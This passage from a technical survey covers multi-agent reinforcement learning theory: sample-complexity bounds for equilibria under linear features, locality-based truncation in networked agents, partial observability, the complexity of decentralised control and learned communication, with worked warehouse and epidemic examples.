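Because data become outdated whenever a teammate changes policy, Wang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues store old policies instead, which is called policy replay. To learn how to act at step $h$ of an episode, the agents follow a randomly chosen old policy for the first $h-1$ steps, which takes them to a variety of states, and then act with their current policies. They learn the last step first and work backwards, so the values of later steps are already settled. At each step they run a no-regret algorithm, as in V-learning, and fit each agent's values by regression on its features.

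Both methods find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, but they spend their samples differently. Cui and colleagues collect a fresh batch of episodes for every round of the no-regret algorithm, which leads to $1/\varepsilon^4$. Wang and colleagues manage with single samples and reach $1/\varepsilon^2$, but their agents explore by picking actions uniformly at random, which costs a factor of $\max_i A_i^5$. With 20 agents, 20 steps per episode and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the formulas favour Wang and colleagues up to about 69 actions per agent and Cui and colleagues beyond that. (The comparison is rough, because the two sets of assumptions differ slightly.)

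Later work removed most of this trade-off. The algorithm in *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) keeps the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate and depends only logarithmically on the number of actions. It estimates from the data how far each policy is from equilibrium, so the agents no longer need uniform exploration. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan et al., 2024) gets a smaller bound by using a simulator that can return to any state the learner has already visited. Both bounds still contain the logarithm of $S$, but for the warehouse's $5^{1001}$ joint states that is only about 1,600.

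Cui and colleagues also have an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium for a team. It uses the one-agent-at-a-time search of Nash-CA but replaces the tabular learner with one that uses features. Their sample bound for potential games is $n^2 d^4 H^7/\varepsilon^3$. For a team, the bound has one fewer factor of $n$, as it does for Nash-CA.

| Source | What the learner finds | Data | Order of the bound, without logarithms |
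|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | coarse correlated equilibrium | live play | $n^2 d^4 H^6 \max_i A_i^5/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cui and colleagues | coarse correlated equilibrium | live play | $n^4 d^4 H^{10}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* | coarse correlated equilibrium | live play | $n^4 d^5 H^6/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Fan and colleagues | coarse correlated equilibrium | simulator, visited states only | $n^2 d^2 H^6/\varepsilon^2$ |
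| Cui and colleagues | Nash equilibrium of a team | live play, one agent learning at a time | $n\, d^4 H^7/\varepsilon^3$ |

None of these guarantees covers the team optimum. Cui and colleagues allow for some error in the features. If the linear model is off by a total of $\nu$ over an episode, their algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria still returns one with slack $\varepsilon + 4\nu$, and the agents don't have to know $\nu$.

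Estimated values cause another problem, because a best response can jump when an estimate changes slightly. An agent that believes its two actions earn 0.50 and 0.51 always takes the second, but an error of 0.02 could make it always take the first. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore targets a different equilibrium, in which each player favours better actions without committing to the best one and guards against unfavourable behaviour by the others. With a softmax of precision 10, the same agent would take the second action with probability 0.525, and a small error would change that only slightly. The paper proves that the equilibrium policies vary continuously with the estimated payoffs. On coordination benchmarks, its agents did about as well with familiar partners as agents trained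 towards a Nash equilibrium, and did better with unfamiliar ones.

In a large team this smoothing can lose much of the reward. In the partial-credit switch game with 20 agents, a correct switch adds 0.05 to the reward, so at precision 10 each agent picks the right setting with probability 0.62, and the team earns 0.62 instead of 1. With 1,000 agents it earns 0.50, about what coin tosses would earn, and the precision would have to grow in proportion to the team to prevent this loss. The Q-functions of Gonzales and colleagues also take the whole joint action as input. Their regret, the cumulative shortfall from equilibrium, grows as $\sqrt{K d^3H^3}$ over $K$ episodes, times other factors, so it avoids exponential growth in the number of agents only if a small $d$ is enough to describe the joint actions.

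### A game where the features work and one where they fail

These bounds require each agent's values to stay linear in its features as the others change their behaviour. Cui and colleagues show that this holds exactly in congestion games, in which each player picks a set of facilities, such as roads, and the reward from each facility depends on how many players use it. Once the others' policies are fixed, each road has an expected reward for one more driver, and the value of a route is the sum of these rewards over its roads. A driver who may choose any subset of 20 roads has 1,048,576 actions but needs only 20 features, one per road.

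In that game each driver has its own reward, but the property still holds if every driver receives the total reward instead. Adding a driver to a road changes the total by an amount that depends only on who else uses that road. The value of a route is therefore a constant plus a sum over its roads, so 21 features are enough.

Congestion games have a single state, and the assumption is much harder to satisfy in games with many states. Suppose two agents see which of 20 lamps are lit, each agent presses a left or right button, and the team earns 1 if they press the same one. The game is easy to solve, since both can always press left. But if agent 2 chooses its button by an arbitrary rule based on the lamp pattern, agent 1's expected reward for pressing left is the probability that agent 2 presses left for that pattern, which can be any function of the pattern. Representing all such functions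 takes more than a million features.

Wang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose agent $i$'s values are linear against *every* policy of the others, and take two such policies that differ only in one state $s^*$. The difference between the two weight vectors is orthogonal to the features of every other state, but not to those of $s^*$ if the others' actions there affect what happens to agent $i$. The features of $s^*$ must then lie outside the span of the other states' features, which can be true of at most $d$ states when the features have $d$ dimensions. Across all $n$ agents, the players' actions can affect the transitions in at most $dn$ states, so the game is close to a small tabular game.

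Requiring linearity only against policies that the algorithm might use avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues restrict the condition to policies that choose the action with the highest linear score. In the lamp game, if the only features are "left" and "right", such a policy ignores the lamps, so agent 1's reward no longer depends on their pattern and two features suffice. Cui and colleagues use a larger class of policies, which depends on the details of their algorithm. In both cases, someone must choose features that keep both the policies and the values simple, and the theorems give no method for choosing them.

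In the fleet with a fixed priority zone, whether the Q-function splits into separate terms depends on the policy class. If every robot looks only at its own zone, robot $i$'s Q-function is a sum of one term for its own zone and action and one term for each other robot's zone. That takes $15 + 5\cdot 999 = 5{,}010$ features in place of $5^{1000}$ joint states. If robot 2's rule depended on every robot's zone, the Q-function would no longer split up this way.

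The algorithms in the table don't cover even this fleet, because they require linearity for arbitrary functions of the next joint state. Wang and colleagues have a second algorithm that requires it only for functions in the agent's class. Each agent keeps a probability distribution over whole policies, estimates the value of all of them against its teammates' current choices, and shifts probability towards the better ones. This produces a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no agent gains by abandoning it for another policy in its class. For the 1,000 robots, with $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the bound is more than $10^{24}$ episodes. Solving each robot's small table separately took about 3 million steps of the whole fleet, so a polynomial bound can still be far larger than the number of samples the structure requires.

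### Influence that fades with distance

A learner can use the physical layout of the team instead of assuming that good features are given. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) places the agents on a graph. Agent $i$'s next state depends only on its own action and the current states of itself and its neighbours. Its reward $r_i(s_i,a_i)$ and its policy depend only on its own state and action, and the team maximises the average reward.

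One of their examples is an epidemic. Each node is either susceptible or infected, and its risk of infection grows with the number of infected neighbours. A node can take a measure that lowers this risk. Its reward is 1 while it is healthy, minus a penalty for any measure it takes.

Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards, which in principle depends on the states and actions of the whole network. Now take two starting situations that agree on every agent within $\kappa$ steps of agent $i$ and differ arbitrarily beyond. News travels one link per time step, since a node's next state depends only on its neighbours. After $t$ time steps, agent $i$'s state and action therefore depend only on the starting situation within $t$ links of it. Up to time $\kappa$, they have exactly the same distribution in both cases. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, the two values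 can differ only through later rewards:

$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \;\le\; \sum_{t \ge \kappa+1} \gamma^t\, \bar r \;=\; \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

Qu and colleagues call a bound of the form $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$ the exponential decay property. It lets agent $i$ replace its full Q-function with a truncated one, which depends only on the agents within $\kappa$ steps and averages over the rest. Every value in that average is within $c\rho^{\kappa+1}$ of the true value, so the average is too. The weights depend on which situations came up in training, but *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) notes that the results from any two choices of weights differ by at most $2c\rho^{\kappa+1}$.

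The general bound, with $\rho=\gamma$, is of little use at long horizons. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\bar r = 1$, reducing the error to 0.2, or 1 per cent of the highest value, requires $\kappa = 89$.

Influence usually fades faster than this, because noise washes it out along the way. Suppose that, under any policy, the distribution of agent $i$'s state and action at time $t$ is within $c'\mu^t$ of its long-run distribution in total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities). Two different starts can then differ by at most $2c'\mu^t$ at time $t$, and the same sum gives

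$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \;\le\; \frac{2c'\bar r}{1-\gamma\mu}\,(\gamma\mu)^{\kappa+1}.$$

With $c'=1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, an error below 0.2 takes only $\kappa = 3$.

### Counting the neighbours

The truncated table needs an entry for every combination of states and actions of the nodes within $\kappa$ steps. In the epidemic, a node has two states and, in the simplest case, two actions, so if there are $m$ nodes within $\kappa$ steps, they have $4^m$ combinations. On a line, $m = 2\kappa+1$. On a square grid where each node has four neighbours, $m = 2\kappa^2+2\kappa+1$. If all 1,000 nodes are directly connected, $m = 1{,}000$ for any $\kappa \ge 1$, so truncation doesn't make the table smaller.

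| $\kappa$ | Error, general bound | Error with $\mu=0.5$ | Entries on a line | Entries on a grid | Entries, all 1,000 connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 1.81 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 18.1 | 0.86 | 64 | 1,024 | $10^{602}$ |
| 2 | 17.1 | 0.41 | 1,024 | $6.7\times10^{7}$ | $10^{602}$ |
| 3 | 16.3 | 0.19 | 16,384 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $10^{602}$ |
| 5 | 14.7 | 0.04 | $4.2\times10^{6}$ | $5.3\times10^{36}$ | $10^{602}$ |

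On a line, the method works well if influence fades quickly. On a grid, the table already has $10^{15}$ entries at the radius that gives an error of 0.2. In a fully connected team, each agent either ignores everyone else or keeps the full joint table. At the general rate, the method fails even on a line, because $\kappa = 89$ gives a neighbourhood of 179 nodes and about $10^{107}$ entries.

The warehouse is nearly as bad as a fully connected team, even though no robot affects another directly. The dispatcher is one step from every robot, so any two robots are at most two steps apart. Dense teams whose members are interchangeable allow a different simplification, because only the number of agents in each state matters.

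Without a discount factor, the decay property needs a separate condition. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) measures how far a change in agent $j$'s state alone can shift the distribution of agent $i$'s next state, again in total variation distance. It also counts agent $i$'s influence on itself, through its state and action. If the influences on each agent add up to at most some $\rho < 1$, the decay property holds at rate $\rho$. Consider an epidemic where each infected neighbour infects a node with probability at most 0.1 per step and infected nodes recover with probability 0.5. Each neighbour contributes 0.1 and the node itself contributes 0.5. On a grid, where a node has at most four neighbours, the total is at most 0.9 and the condition holds, but it fails once a node has five neighbours. The condition is sufficient but not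 necessary, so the decay property might still hold on denser networks.

Truncation and features can also be combined. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, fit a linear model to each agent's neighbourhood instead of filling in a table. A larger neighbourhood reduces the truncation error, but the same number of features must then describe more agents. They tested this on simulated paths and grids of 8 to 64 machines, where each machine's health depends on its neighbours' and the learner decides when to intervene. After 3,000 training steps, the best table-based learner earned 0.37 per machine on paths and about 0.06 on grids. On paths, the linear learner with 16 features earned 0.68 with a radius of one and only 0.39 with a radius of three, but with 32 features the larger radius did as well as the smaller one. The looser bounds above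 would suggest a larger neighbourhood than these systems needed.

### Where the network method stops

Qu and colleagues use truncated Q-functions in a gradient method called Scalable Actor Critic. The agents play their current policies for a while, and each estimates its truncated Q-function from its neighbourhood's data. Each agent then adjusts its policy in the direction that appears to raise the team's reward. The exact direction depends on the Q-functions of all agents, but agent $i$ uses only those within $\kappa$ steps, because its actions barely change the Q-functions of agents farther away. Anything that doesn't vary with an agent's own action cancels out of its gradient. Agents have to communicate within this radius while they learn, but not afterwards.

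The method converges to an approximate *stationary point*, a set of policies where the gradient is close to zero, with an error of order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$. The number of samples needed depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood instead of the size of the whole joint state space. This requires every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood to occur with at least some minimum probability, which can be at most one over the number of combinations.

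The result is consistent with the proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that optimal control of queueing networks is EXP-complete, even though such networks also have local interactions. Their proof concerns the best policy for a controller that observes the full state. The gradient method searches only among policies that use local states, and the policy it finds may be much worse than the best of these.

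Zhang, Ren and Li proved that stationary points are Nash equilibria when agents see the joint state. This can fail when agents see only their own states. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give an example in which one agent must act without seeing the state it affects. The state is L, M or R, and the team earns 1 per step in L or R and nothing in M. The action "left" moves the state from R to M and from M to L, and keeps it in L. The action "right" does the reverse. If the agent tosses a fair coin at each step, the state spends a third of its time in M, so the team earns 2/3 per step on average. The gradient is zero at this policy by symmetry, but the policy is not a Nash equilibrium. Choosing "left" with probability 1/4 earns 10/13, and always choosing the same action earns 1 in the long run.

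The coin toss is the agent's worst policy, so a learner with noisy gradients would soon drift away from it. The example shows that a point with zero gradient need not be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that learning tends to get stuck at such points.

Local optima are a more serious danger, since noise doesn't move a learner away from them so easily. Zhang, Shi and colleagues use a game in which two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, earning 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$ and 0 otherwise. Both choosing $b$ is an equilibrium, and gradient learning that starts nearby stays there, much as in the climbing game.

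The remedy is to add a bonus for randomness (entropy) to each agent's objective. A strong enough bonus outweighs the curvature that gives the reward several peaks, leaving the objective with a single peak. The method is then guaranteed to converge to the global optimum over local policies, but of the modified objective, not of the original reward.

In the two-action game, the reward has a curvature of 2, so the theorem requires an entropy weight above 2. At a weight of 2, each agent's best policy chooses $a$ with probability 0.60, and the team earns 0.88 on average, less than the 1 it would earn at the poor equilibrium. A weight of 0.75 is enough to leave a single peak in this game, and the team then earns 1.66.

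## What partial observability and limited communication change

The agents in the network methods act on their own states to keep the tables small. The warehouse dispatcher has to act on partial information because it sees only $k$ robots at each step.

Limited observation therefore changes the goal as well as the difficulty of reaching it, because the team optimum and the deviations that an equilibrium must withstand are both restricted to policies the agents can carry out with what they see. A learner with a simulator can see every robot during training, so only the size of the table prevents it from learning the optimal policy that uses the full joint state. Anand and Karmarkar argue that agents with limited communication could not learn that policy.

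### A crowd that leans one way or the other

The following example shows a consequence of restricting the policy class. Suppose the warehouse has two zones, A and B, and the robots never move. Either 60 per cent of them are in A and 40 per cent in B, or the reverse. At each step, the dispatcher sees the zone of one randomly chosen robot and then gives priority to A or B. The team's reward is the share of robots in the priority zone.

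A policy without memory consists of two probabilities of choosing A, $p$ after seeing a robot in A and $q$ after seeing one in B. The values below use a discount factor of 0.95.

| Dispatcher's policy | Crowd leans to A | Crowd leans to B |
|---|---|---|
| always choose A ($p=q=1$) | 12 | 8 |
| always choose B ($p=q=0$) | 8 | 12 |
| follow the observed robot ($p=1$, $q=0$) | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| see all the robots and choose the fuller zone | 12 | 12 |

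The last policy is outside the class. Within the class, only "always A" earns 12 when the crowd leans to A, and only "always B" does when it leans to B, so no policy is best from both starting states. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state because the agent can choose separately in each state. Here both crowds can produce the same observation, and when they do, the dispatcher has to respond to them in the same way.

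There is also no exact equilibrium here. The definition of an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium used so far requires the inequality to hold from every starting state. The dispatcher is the only player with a decision to make, so an exact equilibrium would have to earn 12 from both crowds, and no policy does. To find the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which an approximate equilibrium exists, add the two shortfalls per step, which are $0.2(1 - 0.6p - 0.4q)$ when the crowd leans to A and $0.2(0.4p+0.6q)$ when it leans to B. Their sum is $0.2 - 0.04(p-q)$, which is at least 0.16, so one of the shortfalls is at least 0.08 per step, or 1.6 over the effective horizon of 20 steps. Following the observed robot achieves exactly this, so an approximate equilibrium exists exactly when $\varepsilon \ge 1.6$. The threshold falls as the dispatcher sees more robots.

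Fixing a starting distribution removes the problem. If the crowd leans to A with probability $w$, the dispatcher should always choose B when $w$ is below 0.4, follow the observed robot when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and always choose A when $w$ is above 0.6. In general, a memoryless policy is a list of probabilities, and its value changes continuously with them. The set of these lists is closed and bounded, so some policy attains the highest value. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) proves this for one agent and also shows that, after each observation, some best memoryless policy mixes at most as many actions as there are states that can produce that observation.

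A team has one value to maximise, so the same argument applies. The best joint policy in the class is an exact equilibrium for that starting distribution. If the robots must share one policy, the best joint policy is an equilibrium between the dispatcher and the fleet as a whole. Games in which players have separate rewards need other proofs, because they have no common value to maximise. For games among many similar players, the existence proofs in *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) fail once players see only their own state or a compressed summary of the crowd. The paper leaves open whether even a "subjective" equilibrium exists in those cases, meaning one in which players do well by their own learned estimates.

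### Why a best response needs memory

With full observation, a player whose teammates keep their policies fixed faces an ordinary MDP, and the methods for finding equilibria one agent at a time rely on this. A robot that sees only its own zone and the priority doesn't face an MDP in its observations, because where priority goes next depends on the dispatcher's requests, which depend on where the other robots are. If priority has stayed at zone 4 for fifty steps, much of the fleet is probably near zone 4 and priority will probably stay. If priority reached zone 4 by a random slip a moment ago, it will probably leave. The robot's current observation is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the probabilities of the next one, and the Markov property fails. Anand and Karmarkar point this out, and their algorithm gets around it by simulating $k$ robots together during training.

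An agent in this position faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) describes two known differences from MDPs: policies with memory can do much better than memoryless ones, and among memoryless policies, random ones can do much better than deterministic ones. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that look the same. In room 1 the left button earns a reward of 1 and takes the robot to room 2, in room 2 the right button earns 1 and takes it back, and the wrong button does nothing. A robot that starts in room 1 and always presses left earns 1 in total. Pressing a random button each time earns 0.5 per step on average, or 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.95. Alternating between left and right earns the maximum of 20, but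 the robot has to remember which button it pressed last.

Memory also helps the dispatcher with the leaning crowd. If both crowds are equally likely at the start and it has seen $a$ robots in A and $b$ in B, the odds that the crowd leans to A are $1.5^{\,a-b}$ to 1. Its best policy is to choose whichever zone has come up more often so far, which earns about 11.1 from either crowd, compared with 10.4 without memory and 12 with a full view. When the two crowds are equally likely, following the latest robot is an exact equilibrium among memoryless policies, but a dispatcher allowed to count could gain about 0.7 by deviating, so an equilibrium in one policy class can fail in a larger one. Even with memory, no policy is best from both crowds, since "always A" still earns 12 from one of them.

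In general, the agent would have to remember everything it has observed. A warehouse robot has 25 possible observations per step (five zones and five priorities), so after ten steps there are about $10^{14}$ possible observation histories. The standard remedy is to replace the history with a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen. This turns the POMDP into an MDP with a continuum of states. In the crowd example, the belief reduces to the single number $a-b$, but for the whole warehouse it would be a distribution over $5^{1001}$ joint states.

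With several agents, an agent's own belief is not enough to choose its action, because what it should do also depends on what its teammates have seen and how they will respond. Each agent has seen different things, so their beliefs differ. Garrido-Merchán attributes the extra difficulty of decentralised control to this lack of a common belief.

### How hard the team optimum becomes

Finding the best decision rules can be hard even when a team acts only once. *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) studies two agents that cannot communicate. Each agent sees its own observation and chooses an action, and a known table gives the cost for every combination of observations and actions. A planner who saw both observations could look up the best pair of actions. Each agent must instead choose using only its own observation, so the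 two agents need rules that work well together across all pairs of observations. Finding the best two rules is NP-hard, even if each agent has only two actions and every cost is 0 or 1.

Graph colouring shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a referee shows each of two agents a vertex of a graph, either the same vertex or two neighbouring ones, and each agent names one of three colours without communicating. They win if they name the same colour for the same vertex and different colours for neighbours. They can always win only if the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match, and deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete.

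An equilibrium of this game is easy to find. If the graph has 100 vertices, 300 edges and at least one neighbour for every vertex, the referee can ask 700 different questions, 100 with the same vertex and 600 with an ordered pair of neighbours. If all are equally likely and one agent's rule is fixed, the other can find its best reply one vertex at a time. Every improvement wins at least one more question, so alternating between the agents reaches an exact equilibrium after at most 700 improvements. However, the equilibrium may not be a good one. If one agent always says "red" and the other always says "blue", they win 600 of the 700 questions, and neither can do better alone, even if the graph has a colouring that wins all 700. Tsitsiklis and Athans regard equilibrium rules, which they call person-by-person optimal, as relatively easy to find. They say the real difficulty is that there is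 no simple test for whether such rules are also the best for the team.

The problem is much harder over multiple time steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied the decentralised POMDP, in which several agents share one reward and each acts on the history of its own observations. A planner knows the whole model and must decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total within $T$ steps, where $T$ is smaller than the number of states. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Under the same restriction on $T$, the problem is P-complete for an MDP and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm for the team problem without relying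 on any unproven assumption, and an exact algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof resembles the colouring game on an exponentially large board. It starts from the problem of deciding whether square tiles of given types can cover an $n\times n$ grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. The environment picks two squares with $4\log_2 n$ coin flips. Each agent sees only the flips for its own square and then names a tile type. The environment records a few facts, such as whether the squares are the same or adjacent, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the game lasts about 40 steps and has few states, but each agent's policy has to assign a tile to 1,048,576 squares.

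Bernstein and colleagues show that the problem remains NEXP-complete for three or more agents even if their joint observations always determine the state. Their proof adds a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, so it can't use what it sees. Accepting an approximate optimum doesn't help in general either, according to a result cited in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), which instead seeks locally optimal joint policies with limited memory.

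Some restrictions make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify classes with independent transitions and observations whose complexity ranges from P to NEXP, and give polynomial-time algorithms for two kinds of goal-directed problem. They also find that communication does not change the worst-case complexity of any class they consider, although it can improve the team's performance.

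### How many samples hidden states can cost

These results assume a known model, so they concern computation. A learner that doesn't know the model can also need exponentially many samples, even if it is the only agent. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (2016) proves this even when the learner only wants the best policy among those that use just the current observation. In the hard example, the learner chooses among $K$ actions at each of $H$ steps and gets essentially no feedback along the way, so it has to test the $K^H$ paths separately.

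This is the switch game with time steps in place of agents. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 action sequences, although the environment needs only about 40 states to record the step and whether the learner has made a mistake. If the learner could see a mistake immediately, it would need at most 21 episodes, because each failed episode would reveal the right action at one more step.

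Settling for an equilibrium makes the switch game trivial but doesn't help here, because one player controls all 20 steps, so an approximate equilibrium is an approximate optimum. Hidden states can therefore require exponentially many samples even under every weaker goal that helps when there are many joint actions. Avoiding this takes assumptions about what the agents can see or tell each other.

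### Observations that reveal enough

A learner doesn't have to guess blindly if the observations contain some information about every hidden state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) makes this precise using a matrix of the probabilities of each joint observation in each state. A game is $\alpha$-weakly revealing if the $S$-th singular value of this matrix is at least $\alpha$, where $S$ is the number of states. Any two distributions over states then produce distributions over observations that are at least $\alpha$ times as far apart in Euclidean distance.

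In the leaning crowd example, the matrix has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere. Its singular values are 1 and 0.2, so $\alpha = 0.2$. The learner can tell the crowds apart, but the difference between them is only a fifth as large in the observations. For a single agent, *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) proves that the number of samples must grow as $1/\alpha^2$ in the worst case, a factor of 25 here, and an existing algorithm matches this growth. The lower bound also grows in proportion to the number of actions. It covers only one decision maker, so it doesn't settle whether the number of samples a team needs to find an equilibrium must grow with the product of its members' action counts.

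The method of Liu and colleagues does pay for the product. It keeps a set of all the models that explain the data almost as well as the best one. For every joint policy and every player, it takes the highest value that any of these models allows. It treats the results as the payoffs of one enormous game, computes an equilibrium of that game, plays it for an episode and updates the set. The number of episodes it needs is

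$$\frac{\text{a polynomial in } S,\ \textstyle\prod_i A_i,\ \prod_i O_i,\ H \text{ and } 1/\alpha}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $O_i$ is the number of observations agent $i$ can receive. With 20 agents, two actions and two observations each, the two products alone multiply to about $10^{12}$. If a single joint observation doesn't reveal enough and the agents need $m$ steps of observations, the bound contains the product of the action counts to the power $m$.

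The method can target a Nash equilibrium, a coarse correlated equilibrium or the stricter correlated equilibrium, in which a player knows its own part before it decides whether to deviate. The players may use their whole private histories, and the guarantee is for a fixed starting distribution, so the existence problem in the crowd example doesn't arise. During training, the method pools all players' observations and actions. After training, each player acts on its own history, and also uses a shared random number if the equilibrium is correlated.

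Pooling observations and actions can be essential when the other players are outside the learner's control. Liu and colleagues construct games between two opponents in which a learner's regret grows exponentially with episode length if it never sees the opponent's observations and actions. This happens even though the joint observations reveal the state perfectly and the learner knows the opponent's fixed policy. The exponential growth disappears if the players can watch a replay after each episode.

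The condition is easy to satisfy because it concerns the joint observations. If every robot sees its own zone and the priority, the observations of the whole fleet determine the joint state, so $\alpha = 1$. Bernstein and colleagues proved NEXP-completeness for this same case. The two results are compatible because the guarantee of Liu and colleagues covers only the number of samples. Their algorithm has to compare all joint policies, and they describe it as computationally inefficient.

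### Sharing information on a schedule

To keep the computation manageable as well, *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) lets the agents share part of what they know while they act. The common information is everything that all agents know, and the rest is private. Under one-step delayed sharing, for example, all agents learn every observation and action one step late, so the only private information is each agent's latest observation.

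The common information can then serve as a common belief. A hypothetical planner sees only the common information and gives each agent a rule, called a prescription, that specifies an action for each possible private observation. All agents can compute the same prescriptions themselves, so nobody has to send them. The planner can work backwards from the last step as in an ordinary MDP, provided that the probabilities of the state and the private observations, given the common information, don't depend on the agents' earlier policies. Delayed sharing has this property because everyone knows which actions the agents took.

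Even with sharing, the number of possible common histories grows exponentially with time. Liu and Zhang therefore also assume an observability condition like the revealing condition, with a constant written here as $\beta$ because $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For any two distributions $b$ and $b'$ over states, the sum of absolute differences between the resulting distributions of joint observations must be at least $\beta$ times the sum of absolute differences between $b$ and $b'$. If observations are informative, beliefs based on different old data soon agree, so the agents can drop all but the most recent steps of the history.

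Liu and Zhang prove that if observations are informative or agents share information, but not both, computing an approximate Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard even for teams. With perfect sharing but uninformative observations, the team acts as one agent facing an arbitrary POMDP. The case with informative observations but no sharing resembles a construction by Bernstein and colleagues, in which one agent sees the whole state but cannot affect it, while another takes all the actions with poor observations.

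With both assumptions, a learner finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a team with a number of samples and a running time of at most

$$(AO)^{\,C\beta^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\beta\varepsilon}}\;\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant, and $A$ and $O$ are the products of all agents' action and observation counts. Theorists call such bounds quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. But this hides two large costs. With $n$ agents, both $\log(AO)$ and $\log O$ grow in proportion to $n$, so the logarithm of the whole bound grows as $n^2$. The dependence on $\beta$ is also severe. In the crowd example $\beta = 0.2$, so $\beta^{-4}$ is 625. With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent, which is roughly the number of recent steps to remember, is smaller than the episode length only for episodes of more than about 9,000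 steps. For shorter ones, the learner might as well remember everything.

The agents follow the sharing schedule both while they learn and while they act. The learner also has to estimate how private observations are distributed, so it needs every agent's data during training.

Liu and Zhang also consider the team optimum, where the planner must choose the best joint prescription at each step. This is the one-shot problem of Tsitsiklis and Athans again, and it is NP-hard even with two agents. It becomes tractable if, for example, only one agent at a time influences the state and the rewards add up over agents, or if the agents form a hierarchy in which each knows everything the agents below it know. Under one-step delayed sharing, having separate states, observations and rewards for each agent is also enough. The planning time is then polynomial in the number of agents.

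### Learning what to communicate

A fixed communication schedule doesn't address which messages are worth sending. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) lets each agent choose at every step what to share beyond a basic schedule, and subtracts a penalty for the extra messages from the team's reward. The target is the team optimum for this net reward, not an equilibrium.

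Whether this is tractable depends on what each agent knows when it acts, which control theorists call the information structure. The structure is *quasi-classical* if every agent knows everything that was known to the agents whose earlier actions influenced what it sees. An agent then has no reason to signal through its actions, because the others already know whatever those actions could reveal. The warehouse is not quasi-classical, because the dispatcher's requests change the priority that robots see, but the robots don't know which zones the dispatcher had seen.

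Without a quasi-classical information structure, finding a near-optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard even if the joint observations are informative, because high penalties for sending messages can keep agents from sharing enough to make the structure quasi-classical. Communication can also break a structure that is already quasi-classical, so the theory adds conditions to preserve it. The most restrictive condition requires agents to decide what to share using only their common information. They may still share private observations, but the decision to share can't depend on those observations. If it could, choosing the messages would again be a one-shot team decision problem, which is NP-hard.

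Under these conditions, if the decision problem at each step is tractable, several standard sharing schedules allow the team to learn an approximate optimum using quasi-polynomial time and samples. The running time still depends on the joint actions and joint private information, so it is exponential in the number of agents. The agents communicate throughout, and some of them also share extra actions during training.

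Liu, You and Zhang tested the method on two small benchmarks, using a one-step delayed schedule as the basis. In the first, a tiger hides behind one of two doors, and the agents must locate it from noisy sounds. Over ten steps, the team earned 3.31 without extra messages, 3.37 with a penalty of 0.1 per shared item, 3.69 with a penalty of 0.01, and 3.87 when it shared everything without penalty. On the second, a three-by-three grid, the corresponding figures were 0.73, 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Extra information can't lower the best achievable value, since agents can ignore it, so the drop to 0.15 must come from the learning method, perhaps because a longer common history is harder to learn from. Over four steps, full sharing did best on the grid as well, at 0.48.

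### Agents that never affect each other's states

All of these bounds contain products over agents. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, avoid these products and need no communication by assuming that agents affect each other only through their rewards. Each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and its observation only on its own state. The rewards must also have a potential, as they do in any team.

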